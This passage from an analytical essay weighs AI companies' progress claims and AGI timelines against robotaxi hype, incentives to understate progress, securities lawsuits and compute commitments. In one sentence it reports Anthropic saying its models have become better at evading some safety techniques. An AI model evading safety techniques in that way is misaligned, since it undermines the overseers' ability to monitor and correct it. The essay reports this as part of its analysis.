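The limit to "well-specified" tasks matters because AI is easiest to train and score on tasks with clear goals, much as a robotaxi is easiest to run in a sunny Phoenix suburb. A doubled pace of progress on these tasks doesn't mean that AI is also improving twice as fast at vaguer work.

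### Reasons to understate progress

AI companies sometimes gain by understating their progress, which robotaxi developers almost never did, except in front of a regulator. Faster progress can bring stricter regulation and public alarm about jobs, and it can oblige a company to follow its own safety rules. A company that explains what is speeding it up also helps its rivals, which was Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions.

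METR judged that Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 had understated how much the company's progress had sped up. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's prospectus played down the danger of AI to make it sound as much like a normal company as possible.

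Google DeepMind gave two accounts of AI's contribution to its own progress within two months. According to Decrypt, the lab said in October 2026 that it had found no significant speed-up from AI. Its internal index of model capability had risen at a steady rate, and it attributed one model's above-trend result to more computing power and investment in the organisation. On 29 November, The News International reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had said in an interview that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

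Both can be true if AI's help came mainly after the report's data ended, or if it was needed only to keep up the old pace. The audiences also differed. A measured report is likely to reach officials and safety researchers, while an interview about new models reaches customers, investors and possible recruits. Tesla likewise described its software differently to the California DMV and to shareholders. The October report deserves more weight because it included figures.

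Warnings of danger are harder to interpret, because calling a model dangerous also suggests that it is powerful, which can help advertise it. Nolan reports that Anthropic spends about 94 of roughly 300 pages on risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the company says its models have become better at evading some safety techniques. These warnings are far more specific than Aurora's remarks about an emerging technology, and an ordinary software company would leave them out. But Amodei's interviewer at the Council on Foreign Relations raised the cynical view that the company's mission was all marketing.

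Lawsuits give companies much more reason to be careful when describing the present than when forecasting the future. Law360's *3 Trends From AI-Related Securities Class Action Dismissals* (2025) counted 34 investor lawsuits over AI claims since 2023. Judges had ruled on requests to dismiss nine of them, and threw out at least part of each. Investors in GigaCloud, an online marketplace, could proceed with a claim that its "complex AI software" was really manual work that took 100 IT employees. Investors in Vicor, a maker of power components, lost because the company had only said what it expected from a customer. Once Anthropic is listed, the safe harbor will cover its leaders' forecasts too.

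### Are the timelines sales talk?

A critic can make a good case against AI companies' timelines from the companies' own conduct. The companies need enormous sums, and an executive trying to raise them would forecast rapid progress whether or not she expected it, so the forecast alone is weak evidence. Thais (2024), in *Misrepresented Technological Solutions in Imagined Futures*, argued that plentiful funding with short deadlines pushes AI developers to exaggerate how fast they are progressing, and called self-driving perhaps the most over-hyped AI technology of all. AGI has no agreed definition, so a company can declare that it has been reached or redefine it as something further off. When Amodei's forecast about code failed, he narrowed it to his own company and its customers.

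The critic's best evidence is what the companies buy. In March 2025 Amodei was 70 or 80% confident that within two to four years AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields and do any job a person can do on a computer. A company that was sure of this would buy all the computing power it could. Patel asked him why he didn't, and Amodei replied that a company that bought that much could go bankrupt if the growth came only a year late. Anthropic's commitments up to 2030 require its revenue to grow by about half, and it nearly grew that much in a single quarter. These commitments show that its managers expect a much larger business, but they would make sense without AGI. Some are also easy to cancel. Your AI Reference, citing CNBC, reported that Anthropic would pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side could end the deal with 90 days' notice.

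The best reply is that the forecasts have been too useful to be just advertising. Legg had nothing to sell in 2009, Kokotajlo was willing to give up money for his independence, and METR found faster progress than Anthropic had reported. Professional forecasters with no stake were years off in predicting the rise in mathematics scores. Amodei could also sincerely be 75% sure and still be cautious about computing power, because a one-in-four chance of ruin is too high for any company. Sceptics who reasoned from self-driving have made large mistakes too. Thais wrote in 2024 that companies had tested only a handful of prototype vehicles on public roads, when Waymo was already selling driverless rides in Phoenix and San Francisco.

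The reply is stronger for claims about a named skill or next year's sales than for claims about AGI. Outsiders can check claims about skills and sales within months, and the companies' record on them is mixed but respectable. Nobody has yet scored a forecast of AGI as correct. Amodei's forecast of two to four years puts AGI between March 2027 and March 2029. If it slips by the same ratio as his forecast about code, the range becomes 2030 to 2037. Applying the ratio for Anthropic's revenue instead shortens the wait, giving 2026 to 2027. Readers who have to plan for AGI have reason to treat his dates as possible and also to prepare for a wait several times as long.
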